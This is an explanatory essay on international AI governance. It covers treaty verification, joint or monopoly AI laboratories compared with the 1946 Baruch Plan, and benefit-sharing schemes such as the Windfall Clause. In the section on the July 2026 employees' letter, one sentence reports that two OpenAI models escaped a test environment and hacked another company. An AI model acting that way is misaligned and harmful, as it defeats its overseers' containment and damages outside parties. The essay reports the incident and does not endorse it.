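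An agreement could also become harder to keep as it aged. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled two rivals that pause frontier AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. With more compute, a country that cheats reaches the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In the model, cooperation can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. Reducing the cost of inspections, which concerned Baker, would therefore also make an agreement last longer.

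### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Clark had co-authored the 2020 report.

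Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the statement doesn't ask anyone to stop. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary. The statement mentions neither verification nor compute, but a company won't slow down just because a rival promises to, so any tool for pacing the whole field would need some of the methods that Shavit and Baker described.

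The signatories agreed on less than one might expect from how many there were. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Gold reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government and that Anthropic welcomed the agreement on the need for such tools. Neither company's statement committed it to letting anyone inspect its chips.

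John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government stepped in. Shavit had listed several steps companies could take without a treaty: publishing hashes of their training transcripts, helping to build neutral computing clusters and letting outsiders practise inspecting their chips. He acknowledged that the transcripts wouldn't prove that a company hadn't also trained a model in secret.

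## Joint laboratories and a single international developer

Inspectors watching many separate developers may miss one, so several authors suggested that states do the research together in a jointly owned laboratory. This could mean either of two very different institutions. One is a shared laboratory like CERN, where states split the cost of machines that most of them couldn't afford alone, and any country is still free to build its own particle accelerator. The other is a monopoly, where the joint laboratory is the only place the work is legal and governments have to stop everyone else, including their own companies. Both need money and scientists, but a monopoly also needs a legal limit, inspectors and penalties, so it has all the difficulties of an inspecting agency as well.

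People use the name "CERN for AI" for both a joint laboratory and a single international developer. Philipp Slusallek, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, used it to mean an open laboratory. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, used it to mean "the world's only artificial general intelligence project", which is much closer to a 1946 American plan for atomic energy than to CERN.

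### The Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, traced how that plan came about. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, and by David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company. The committee asked a group of consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to write a proposal, which they finished by March.

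The consultants assumed that inspections alone couldn't stop a country from building a bomb. They proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's nuclear raw materials and would itself carry out every activity with a military use. Countries could still run power stations and do peaceful research. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases once the Authority existed. The Authority would spread its own plants over several countries, so that no state would hold them all if the arrangement broke down.

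Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the UN talks, changed the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946, the date Williams (2005) gives. His version left mining and refining to private companies and abolished the Security Council veto in atomic matters. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, whereas the original report, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, had relied on transparency and cooperation. He wanted a survey of Soviet resources to come first, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets while the Americans still had their bombs and could abandon the plan with little loss.

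Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In the final vote that December, ten members supported the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

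### Designs for AI before 2023

Daniel Dewey made the connection with AI early. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, considered a future in which AI systems quickly become far more capable than people. He worried that many projects would be unable or unwilling to pay for solving the problem of control, so one careful developer wouldn't end the danger. He saw four kinds of strategy that might:

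- international coordination;
- an AI system that acts on its own authority;
- a project that uses powerful AI to stop the others;
- some other decisive technological advantage.

One proposed form of coordination was a joint international project with a monopoly on hazardous development, in the spirit of the Baruch Plan. Dewey admitted that this might be politically intractable.

Most of the other early designs did not restrict AI development elsewhere. The Institute for Law & AI's review describes several. In Slusallek's laboratory, data and knowledge would flow freely between collaborators. Luke Kemp and his co-authors asked the UN for an AI research organisation that would mainly build systems in the public interest, for example to help meet international targets, and secondarily do careful basic research. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger proposed a neutral hub that would do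 basic research, study AI's risks to society, develop norms for its use and train researchers. A group of like-minded states would found the hub and later open it to everyone, possibly under an agreement with the UN.

Charlotte Stix preferred a network of affiliated laboratories with a European headquarters to coordinate them. LAION, a group that releases open AI models and data, later called for a publicly governed computing centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips.

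Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted both a UN project to build AGI and a watchdog to halt unlawful programmes. Their proposal is harder to classify because the UN project would have a monopoly if their Benevolent AGI Treaty outlawed all national programmes, but would be one developer among several if it outlawed only the reckless ones.

The open designs suited AI systems that nobody thought especially dangerous. If a model could help someone make a weapon, a laboratory that shared everything would spread that ability too. Because of this risk, the 2023 proposals favoured narrower research or tighter control.

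### The AI Safety Project and the Island

Ho and colleagues made the narrower proposal, an AI Safety Project that would bring together leading researchers to work on making advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. It would have large amounts of computing power, its own engineers, and access to companies' models under negotiated agreements. The case for public funding is that safety research benefits everyone, so each company has a reason to leave it to the others.

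The Project would resemble CERN and ITER, the international fusion project in France, but companies and civil society could take part as well as governments. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to lead it at first, because perceptions of AI risk vary between countries. Membership would broaden later. The Project would not require anyone to stop training models. It would publish its safety findings and could license other commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members, as an incentive to join.

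Ian Hogarth had proposed an "Island" three months earlier in his Financial Times essay. *Why Creating an ‘Island’ for God-Like AI Might Not Be the Best Approach* (2023), a sceptical blog post, describes it as a place where developers could experiment with AGI under controlled and supervised conditions. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarises the essay's milder requests for more research on keeping AI under control, less competition and some government oversight.

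The Island makes little sense without a ban elsewhere, because it protects nobody if a company can run the same experiments outside it. Hogarth soon became chair of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, a national body.

### MAGIC

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) described the ban that would give their consortium its monopoly. They argued that testing a finished model comes too late because a system might gain dangerous abilities during training. Someone would therefore have to monitor training and be ready to stop it, which they thought required a central facility and a halt to everyone else's work. Oppenheimer's group had similarly moved from doubts about inspection to proposing a monopoly.

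Hausenloy and colleagues suggested two limits on the computing power used in training:

- Runs at or above a lower "Frontier Threshold" would need close monitoring, reports and regular audits by the national government.
- Runs at or above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default, except inside MAGIC.

They gave a number only for the ban, 10^24 FLOP, which Miotti described as around the size of ChatGPT. His own paper calls the two limits the danger threshold and the moratorium threshold, and sets stricter rules for systems between them. A company would have to produce positive evidence that its system was safe, and a regulator certified by MAGIC would judge it.

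Governments would order cloud companies to refuse any training run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring, since these companies already track the size of runs. They also wanted a directory of AI chips and export controls against countries that stayed out or broke the rules. They cited an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

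That estimate concerns the most advanced models, and the proposed limit was much lower. By Shavit's figures for the H100, about forty chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. A company could keep forty chips in its own building without using a cloud provider, and satellite images wouldn't reveal them. Enforcement would therefore depend on the chip directory, which doesn't yet exist.

MAGIC would also have to lower its limit over time, as Hausenloy and colleagues accept, because better methods would let developers reach the same performance with less computing. Cheaper chips would meanwhile let more people afford runs above the limit. According to Ho and colleagues, the cost of training a model of a given performance drops about tenfold every two years, partly because of better methods and partly because of cheaper chips. Over a decade, the ban would extend from a few data centres to fairly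 ordinary equipment, and so would the monitoring needed to enforce it.

Researchers at the facility would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people can interpret and whose abilities have known limits. If they could prove such a model safe, they would slowly build more capable ones. If not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Safer designs usually perform worse, which Hausenloy and colleagues call a "safety tax", so a company that used them would lose customers to rivals that didn't. The best argument for a monopoly is that MAGIC would have no rivals. A shared laboratory lacks this advantage, because other companies could ignore its safer designs and sell more capable models.

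Miotti added a "kill switch", a system for detecting emergencies, alerting governments, and halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Regulators would practise with it, for instance by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The system could work without the rest of MAGIC, and Miotti wanted one major country to build it before any treaty.

### What the 1946 plan would have told MAGIC's designers

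Hausenloy and colleagues name several precedents, including the Manhattan Project, CERN and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer. These precedents give their proposal less support than it needs. The paper doesn't mention the Baruch Plan, the one serious attempt to put a dangerous technology under a single international developer.

They cite the Manhattan Project to show that secrets can be kept, even though about 130,000 people worked on it. But Zaidi and Dafoe's chronology includes the exposure of a Soviet spy ring early in 1946, so the project hid the bomb more successfully from the public than from the Soviet Union.

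As Hausenloy and colleagues point out, CERN controls access to its accelerator, but others lack one because of the price, not because a treaty forbids it. The Montreal Protocol is a real ban, but it worked partly because industry had safer substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas the MAGIC paper concedes that there is little empirical evidence yet for safer kinds of AI.

The MAGIC paper leaves open some questions that Zaidi and Dafoe's study would have raised, including the order of the steps. The 1946 talks stalled partly over who would give something up first, and each side proposed a sequence that left the other exposed. For AI, the leading countries would have to shut down their companies' largest projects, and others would have to open their data centres. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and a few other countries begin with national bans, so the leader would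 have to move first, which the Americans refused to do in 1946.

A second open question is who would make decisions. Baruch wanted to remove the veto and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping it, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it was probably worthless because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. MAGIC would have a treaty and many members, but the paper doesn't give a voting rule or explain what would happen if a major power left.

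The consultants of 1946 planned to spread out the Authority's plants in case the arrangement collapsed. Hausenloy and colleagues preferred one very secure site in a neutral place, such as Singapore, though they allow for a network of fewer than ten laboratories for the sake of research diversity. A network would also reassure states that feared a collapse, but it would carry a risk that didn't apply to reactors. Each site with a copy of the model would have the complete model, so more sites would mean more chances of theft.

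The history is also relevant to Miotti's aim of having most major AI powers sign a treaty within twelve months of the Bletchley summit. The UN authorised its atomic energy commission in January 1946, and the talks had failed by the end of the year. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government had given up hope and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda. They found that ambitious plans can win official support quickly, but that this support can be fragile and cynical.

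Zaidi and Dafoe list four conditions that helped the 1946 proposal: fear of the bomb, the recent end of a terrible war, a wave of new international institutions, and scientists who organised in its favour. In 2023 there was some fear of AI, and some scientists had spoken out. Miotti cited a poll, commissioned by his own campaign group, in which 78 per cent of British voters supported a "global watchdog" for AI, but support for a watchdog does not imply support for a single world laboratory. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that public opinion can favour cooperation but is poorly informed and easy to manipulate.

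Some differences make AI a harder case than nuclear technology. In the 1940s governments owned nuclear technology, whereas companies are developing AI and already sell it around the world. The military value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, but nobody knows where the value of AI would level off, so a state would give up more by stopping.

The study only partly counts against MAGIC. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this was one case, that a single shock could have changed the outcome, and that they thought the great powers of 2021 had less opposed interests than Washington and Moscow did in 1946. The United States seriously considered giving up its atomic monopoly, which is encouraging for anyone who proposes something similar. MAGIC's designers had good reason to cite the plan and improve on the parts that failed, but they explicitly set political feasibility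 aside instead.

*Cold War to Code War*, by Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, discusses the Baruch Plan. The group concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be in humanity's interest, and recommends measures to make giving it up politically easier.

### Objections to both kinds of laboratory

Access to models is a problem mainly for the AI Safety Project, because it would depend on companies. Like a foreign inspector, an outside researcher might learn how to build a similar model, and might also copy its weights or imitate it by training on its answers. Ho and colleagues expected companies to resist for this reason, but argued that the Project could restrict its membership and divide up sensitive information, and that much of the work doesn't need full access. Outsiders can test a model for dangerous abilities through an API. Research on a model's internal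 workings does need the weights, but an older model may be enough. This is a good answer for most research, but not for research on behaviour that appears only in the newest systems.

The Project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies building the risky systems. Researchers learn from being near the development work, and a company that lost them would have fewer people to object to a bad decision. Ho and colleagues suggested joint appointments at the Project and a company. Companies would probably accept this for general research but refuse it for their most secret projects.

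MAGIC largely avoids the objection, since the companies would no longer be training the largest models. But it might struggle to recruit, because its scientists would face background checks, monitoring of their private lives, prison for leaks, and a ban on similar work after they left.

Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda doubted that any large government project could speed up safety research much. They argued that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, while AI researchers disagree about what safety means and how to achieve it. The criticism applies to a crash programme with one design to deliver, but a laboratory with many teams could use the disagreement by funding several approaches at once. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising the research might slow it because of this disagreement.

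Security is harder for MAGIC because it would hold the most valuable models in the world. The facility would stay off the internet and divide its staff into groups that couldn't see each other's work. Even its safety research could be dangerous. If its researchers found a way to get the same ability from a much smaller model, somebody who obtained the method could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore wanted MAGIC to vet its results before sharing them, even with scientists from member states.

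That precaution makes the concentration of power worse. In Miotti's version, MAGIC would set the limit that everyone else must obey, certify the regulators who enforce the rules below it, help operate the kill switch, and run the only laboratory exempt from the limit. Most member states would give up the right to build advanced AI and could not directly see how the laboratory used its own. Hausenloy and colleagues offer broad membership and a share of the gains in return, but neither would let a member check whether the staff, or the states that supplied most of them, were using the systems for themselves. The Authority of 1946 would also have combined ownership, research and licensing, but the plan spread its facilities across several countries as a safeguard.

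The Safety Project raises much less of this worry, since companies and governments would keep their own models and the Project could publish its findings. But the Project wouldn't stop anyone from building something dangerous. A government's choice between the two depends mostly on whether it thinks better research can make competing developers safe, or that they will cut corners whatever the research finds.

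### Joint projects in 2026

Miotti wanted a second summit six months after Bletchley, at which states would consider a treaty. The second summit took place in Seoul but did not produce a treaty for a joint developer. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue don't train models.

The plans for a joint developer still come from researchers and campaigners. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* focuses on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Several governments would sponsor and oversee the project, which would continue from AGI to superintelligence. Such a coalition would be easier to assemble than MAGIC, but it would exclude China and give it a strong reason to race. Forethought argues for working out the details now because some event might suddenly make governments receptive. The 1946 plan for international control supports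 this argument, since the United States presented it ten months after dropping the bomb.

A monopoly could also begin inside one country. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that the Defense Production Act, an American law on essential supplies, might let the president direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train frontier models. Experts disagree about whether the president could do this without approval from Congress or the courts. Using the act this way would achieve the national ban that MAGIC's designers wanted as a first step, but its purpose would be to secure an American lead, which would make other countries less likely to join.

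The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI invokes the Baruch Plan by name, which the MAGIC paper does not. Its president, Rufo Guerreschi, describes an alliance of ten non-governmental organisations that is trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Donald Trump to take the lead on a treaty with China. The coalition is still at an early stage, and Trump's government has rejected centralised international control of AI.

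Other campaigners want more time and don't ask for a joint laboratory. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that had published a grim forecast about AI the year before, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post, argues from the history of nuclear control that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952, and the much weaker IAEA followed.

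## Sharing the benefits, from the common good principle to the Frontier AI Collaborative

Under the MAGIC proposal, member states would give up their own advanced AI projects in return for a share of MAGIC's gains. Since 2014, other authors had been asking how people and countries that don't build advanced AI could gain from it. Their proposals, known as benefit sharing, would distribute money, products or access to the technology. Under the first ones, companies would give away part of their profits. The most developed proposal by 2023 was to give countries access to AI systems, partly as a reward for accepting rules.

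### From a principle to a pledge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the common good principle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that developers should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. *Superintelligence 28*, a post from an online reading group on the book, summarises his argument. Bostrom feared that rival projects would neglect safety in order to win, and he thought collaboration would reduce the pressure to do so. He also expected sharing to be easier than it sounds, because extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot. A project that expects enormous gains can therefore promise most of them to others with little loss to its members.

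The best time to promise to share the benefits is early, while nobody knows who will win. But at that stage few people take the subject seriously enough to found a joint project, so Bostrom suggested starting by spreading the common good principle. A member of the reading group objected that everyone would support the principle beforehand, but whoever then pulled ahead would be unlikely to share.

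Bostrom's firmer suggestion was that a company could pledge to give away its profits above some very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year. According to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *windfall clause*, he was the first to propose this.

Bostrom's common good principle spread faster than the pledge. In 2017 AI researchers who met at Asilomar in California endorsed 23 principles. The last one repeats Bostrom's wording too closely to have been written independently, and adds that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes benefit to all of humanity the company's mission, but this is harder to trace to Bostrom because OpenAI had already used similar language when it was founded in 2015. None of these texts named a sum, a date or a recipient.

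### How the Windfall Clause works

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), by O'Keefe, Flynn, Dafoe and colleagues, turned the pledge into a formula. A company that signed would commit, before it had any serious prospect of extreme profits, to donate part of them if they ever came. Extreme profits were those a firm couldn't earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI.

They tied the trigger to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because a fixed sum would shrink relative to a growing world economy. The rates work like income tax brackets, with each higher rate applying only to the profit that falls in its bracket.

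| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Their example is a firm that earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when they expected gross world product to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

1. The first $268 billion of profit is 0.1 per cent of world product, so the firm owes nothing on it.
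2. The next $2.412 trillion takes the firm up to 1 per cent of world product. At a rate of 1 per cent, it owes $24.12 billion.
3. The remaining $2.32 trillion falls in the third bracket. At 20 per cent, the firm owes $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10 per cent of the year's profit. The firm in Bostrom's example, with a profit of $1 trillion, would owe only about $7 billion in the same year.

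O'Keefe and colleagues chose brackets so that a signatory would always gain from earning more. If the 20 per cent rate applied to the whole profit once it passed 1 per cent of world product, a single extra dollar could cost the firm more than $500 billion, so the firm would avoid earning it. The low rate in the second bracket means that a firm would start making small payments well before a windfall, which would show that it meant to keep its promise and would test whether the system worked.

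Signatories also have to stay competitive with firms that don't sign. The exemption solves this problem while a company is growing, but the problem returns once its profits are very large. A rival that made the same $5 trillion but hadn't signed would have $488 billion more to spend every year on chips and researchers.

### Why a firm might sign, and whether it could

The pledge is attractive mainly because it costs a firm little when it signs. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a firm in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of earning such profits by 2060 and would then owe the same amount every year forever. Discounting future payments at about 10 per cent a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $414 million that year.

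The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Discounting at exactly 10 per cent over the 41 years gives about $1 billion. The cost of the clause also rises with a company's chance of a windfall, so a firm with a 10 per cent chance would face ten times the cost of a firm with a 1 per cent chance.

In return, the firm would send a credible signal that it wants AI to benefit everyone. A longer report by O'Keefe and colleagues, *The Windfall Clause* (2020), adds that signing could win goodwill, attract employees who care about social questions and lower political risk. They also expected that payments to people who lose their jobs to automation would make drastic political reactions less likely, which would help the companies too.

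American law requires managers to act in the company's interest, which could count against the pledge. But under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess a reasonable decision, and they have accepted charitable gifts because giving can benefit the company. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court would judge the pledge by its expected cost at the time of signing. They compared it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for a gain of more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for the chief executive of a small company, but the options were worth little when Facebook granted them.

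The comparison with stock options supports the point about timing better than the point about benefit. An option gives an executive a reason to raise the company's value, so shareholders get something in exchange, whereas a firm that pledged its profits would have to argue that the goodwill was worth the cost. The defence also gets weaker the longer a firm waits, because a company that tells investors to expect transformative AI within a few years can't easily call a windfall remote.

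O'Keefe and colleagues discussed two objections at length. One was that governments should tax the windfall instead. They accepted that taxation might be better overall, but a clause needs only the consent of individual firms and can send money abroad, whereas governments mostly spend taxes at home. They also suggested that a clause could excuse a firm whose combined taxes and donations became unreasonable. The other objection was that firms would find loopholes or refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues thought careful drafting could close some loopholes, but a clause alone probably couldn't stop a company that intended to break its commitment.

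They also left open who would spend the money. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Distributor" that would look for the projects that did the most for people's welfare. It could make grants to charities, build infrastructure or pass funds to governments. A body that hands out hundreds of billions of dollars a year would be one of the most powerful institutions in the world, and nobody has settled who would appoint its directors.

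### A bargain between a leader and a laggard

Sharing profits might also make AI development safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyses the clause as a remedy for dangerous competition between firms. If the winner has to give away much of the profits, each firm has less reason to neglect safety to win.

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a paper they marked as preliminary, Stafford and Trager turned from firms sharing money to states sharing knowledge. They asked when a country that leads in AI would share some of its discoveries to get a country behind it to stop racing.

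In their model, each country has a stock of basic AI knowledge, meaning advances that are useful but not decisive. In each period a country can fund research, which may produce a discovery. Each new discovery at the frontier has some chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race and brings the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting loss. Research also occasionally causes failures, such as accidents, that hurt both countries. At the end of the period the leader may share some of its knowledge, which carries no risk of failure for the recipient because the leader has already tested it.

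Sharing lowers the leader's earnings, so the leader will share only if doing so prevents something worse. In one of their examples, each discovery is worth 0.9 units per period. The leader earns all of that from a discovery only it has, and each country earns 0.45 from a discovery they both have. A leader with five discoveries and a laggard with three would earn 3.15 and 1.35. If the leader handed over one more, they would earn 2.70 and 1.80.

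Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends for good. Both sides can gain from keeping the deal. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one country is experimenting.

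The deal often fails, and one of the main reasons is the size of the gap. In the example, the deal holds when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the gap is only one discovery, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning to prefer a race. If the gap is three or more, the leader no longer worries enough about being overtaken to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

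Cooperation depends on high stakes. Cutting the loser's cost from four units to one made the laggard willing to cooperate however far behind it was, but no gap was small enough to make the leader share. Cooperation also depends on the everyday value of AI. If that value is low, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If it is too high, no gap leads to cooperation, since each country wants the benefits of its own discoveries. That case has become more relevant as ordinary AI products have grown into large businesses.

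Stafford and Trager also explain why money may not keep a laggard out of the race. A laggard that receives a single payment can take it and keep racing. With regular payments, the laggard falls further behind while it stays out of the race, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing before that point, so the leader won't begin paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. However, Stafford and Trager also found conditions under which payments work and shared technology doesn't.

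Neither country needs to see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager tested one version in which the laggard can do research in secret and another in which the leader can hide its discoveries, and the bargain still held in some cases of both. But both versions assume that a country can measure a unit of knowledge, a practical problem that Stafford and Trager set aside. They suggest that the leader could hand over all research up to a certain date.

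Their historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb, several of which could have built one within a decade, refused to accept a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states unless they got something in return. From the second half of 1967 the superpowers revised the text, and Article IV of the final version commits the parties to help each other with peaceful nuclear technology.

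The evidence on whether this bargain worked is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite the historian Dane Swango, who argues that the United States was not committed to helping the treaty's members when it ratified, and that it shared technology with some countries outside it. They also cite studies finding that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The danger could be worse with AI. A reactor programme at least looks different from a bomb programme, but nobody knows in advance which AI advance will be decisive, so the leader might hand over most of what the laggard needs.

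Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in a companion paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, so helping it catch up could increase the danger. Between very hostile rivals, the danger may fall as the laggard catches up. Whether sharing is safe therefore depends partly on how the two governments regard each other, which can change faster than a treaty can.

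### The Frontier AI Collaborative

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed a partnership of governments and companies that would obtain advanced AI and make it available to countries that lacked it. They used a different kind of institution as the model for each of the partnership's two purposes.

The Collaborative's development purpose comes from Gavi. Companies have little reason to adapt their systems to poor countries. A model may handle the local language badly, work poorly under local conditions or be too expensive. Firms may also refuse local developers the deeper access they need, for fear of imitation. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes, then buy access to existing systems or pay companies to make suitable ones. Gavi similarly uses advance market commitments, promising to buy a vaccine before it exists so that manufacturers have a reason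 to develop it.

BLOOM is an example of adaptation. Seger and colleagues describe how more than a thousand volunteers built this language model in about a year, while the start-up Hugging Face coordinated the work and the French government funded it. The model works in 46 languages. A Collaborative could pay for such projects, or for better internet connections and training in the places that would use them.

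The other purpose is closer to that of the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium for member states whose normal supplies fail. A country that can count on the reserve has less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. Similarly, the Collaborative would hold powerful AI and give its members safe access. Countries could earn membership by regulating AI more strictly or limiting its military use. Ho and colleagues also thought that a capable neutral group might ease a race between states, since a country that fell behind would have less to fear.

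They called this second purpose more speculative. The group could also use its models defensively, for example to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure or detect disinformation. Experts could study likely threats before other developers' systems produced them.

Ho and colleagues had serious doubts about both purposes. Access to AI alone may do little for a country without reliable internet, trained people or local businesses that can use it. The Collaborative would have to work on all of these, at considerable expense, and they weren't sure it would help poor people more than other development programmes.

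Dual use is the harder problem for powerful general-purpose models. As with an open joint laboratory, wide access would spread the dangers along with the benefits and make models easier to steal. Seger and colleagues report that the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked within about a week of Meta giving researchers restricted access in 2023. Ho and colleagues suggested strict security and excluding states likely to misuse the technology, but both measures would shut out some of the people the Collaborative was supposed to serve.

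Sharing products instead of models would avoid part of the problem. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which someone could also use to find new poisons. A designated group could run the tool under controls and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. A Collaborative that worked like this would be more like a public drug developer than a fuel bank. It would help with disease but give governments less reason to accept AI rules, because they would get no advanced AI of their own.

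### What changed when access replaced money

| Proposal | Who gives | What they give | Who receives it | What the recipient owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies | Part of extreme profits | People anywhere, through a distributor | Nothing |
| Stafford and Trager | The leading state | Tested technical knowledge | A rival close behind | To stay out of the race |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | States, development programmes and companies | AI systems, training and infrastructure | Underserved countries and members of a regime | Possibly stricter rules on AI |

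The later designs could start sooner than a windfall clause, which pays nothing until a company earns profits larger than any firm has ever made. A Collaborative could begin with the models of 2023. The later designs also give recipients something to lose. An inspecting agency or certification scheme needs that leverage, because a company's promise of money gives a government no reason to admit inspectors.

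But the later designs were less precise than the Windfall Clause. Ho and colleagues set no funding amount and no rules for contributions or voting in the Collaborative, so donors could not be held to a specific commitment. Taxpayers would also bear part of the cost, although the companies would gain new customers.

The biggest loss is the common good principle's idea that everyone has a claim to the benefits just by being human. In Stafford and Trager's model, a country matters to the leader because it could join the race or cause accidents by trying. Most poor countries can't do either on any scale, so the leader has no reason to offer them a deal. The Collaborative's development purpose covers these countries, but its reward for joining a regime is worth most to states whose behaviour worries the others.

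The switch to access may not solve the problem that Stafford and Trager found with money. They group payments with arrangements in which the leader lets the laggard use its technology through an API without learning how it works. A country that only has access to a model doesn't get better at building one, and the provider can cut off that access. If a Collaborative offers this kind of access, its members will depend on the leading states' goodwill, which the bargain over knowledge was meant to prevent. Sharing the knowledge would protect them better, but it would also spread the dangerous parts.

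The July 2023 paper cites neither the Windfall Clause nor Stafford and Trager's model, although Dafoe helped write the clause, Trager co-developed the model, and both co-wrote the paper. Dafoe can't have forgotten the clause, since he also co-wrote *Democratising AI* that year. It was most likely left out because a pledge by firms had little relevance to a paper about institutions for states.

### Research, pledges and funds since 2023

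Later writers have mostly kept the idea of using access as a reward. In Belfield's plan, the reward is permission to import advanced chips, which is worth little to a country that can't afford data centres.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists benefit sharing as one way nations could reduce racing. It considers only soft commitments, on the grounds that hard ones are "likely technically infeasible". The Windfall Clause was intended as a hard commitment, though it bound companies to give money, not states to give technology.

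Other research concerns safety knowledge, which a leader might share while giving up less of its advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that sharing it would signal a wish to avoid a race, and that if one state found and shared a solution to the problem of controlling AI, other states would probably adopt it. In the Cold War precedent, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a less hopeful finding from Jeffrey Ding's study of such cooperation, which is that more complex safety technologies require the two sides to work together more and trust each other more, since each risks exposing its own secrets. AI safety methods are probably among the complex cases, because they are closely tied to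 how companies build their models.

No leading AI company had publicly signed a windfall clause by late 2025. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's cap on profits. When OpenAI created a commercial arm in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. The reorganisation of October 2025 replaced the caps with ordinary shares, of which the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent. The foundation now gains at every level of profit, but in the extreme case that worried Bostrom, it would be entitled to roughly a quarter of the profits above the old caps instead of all of them.

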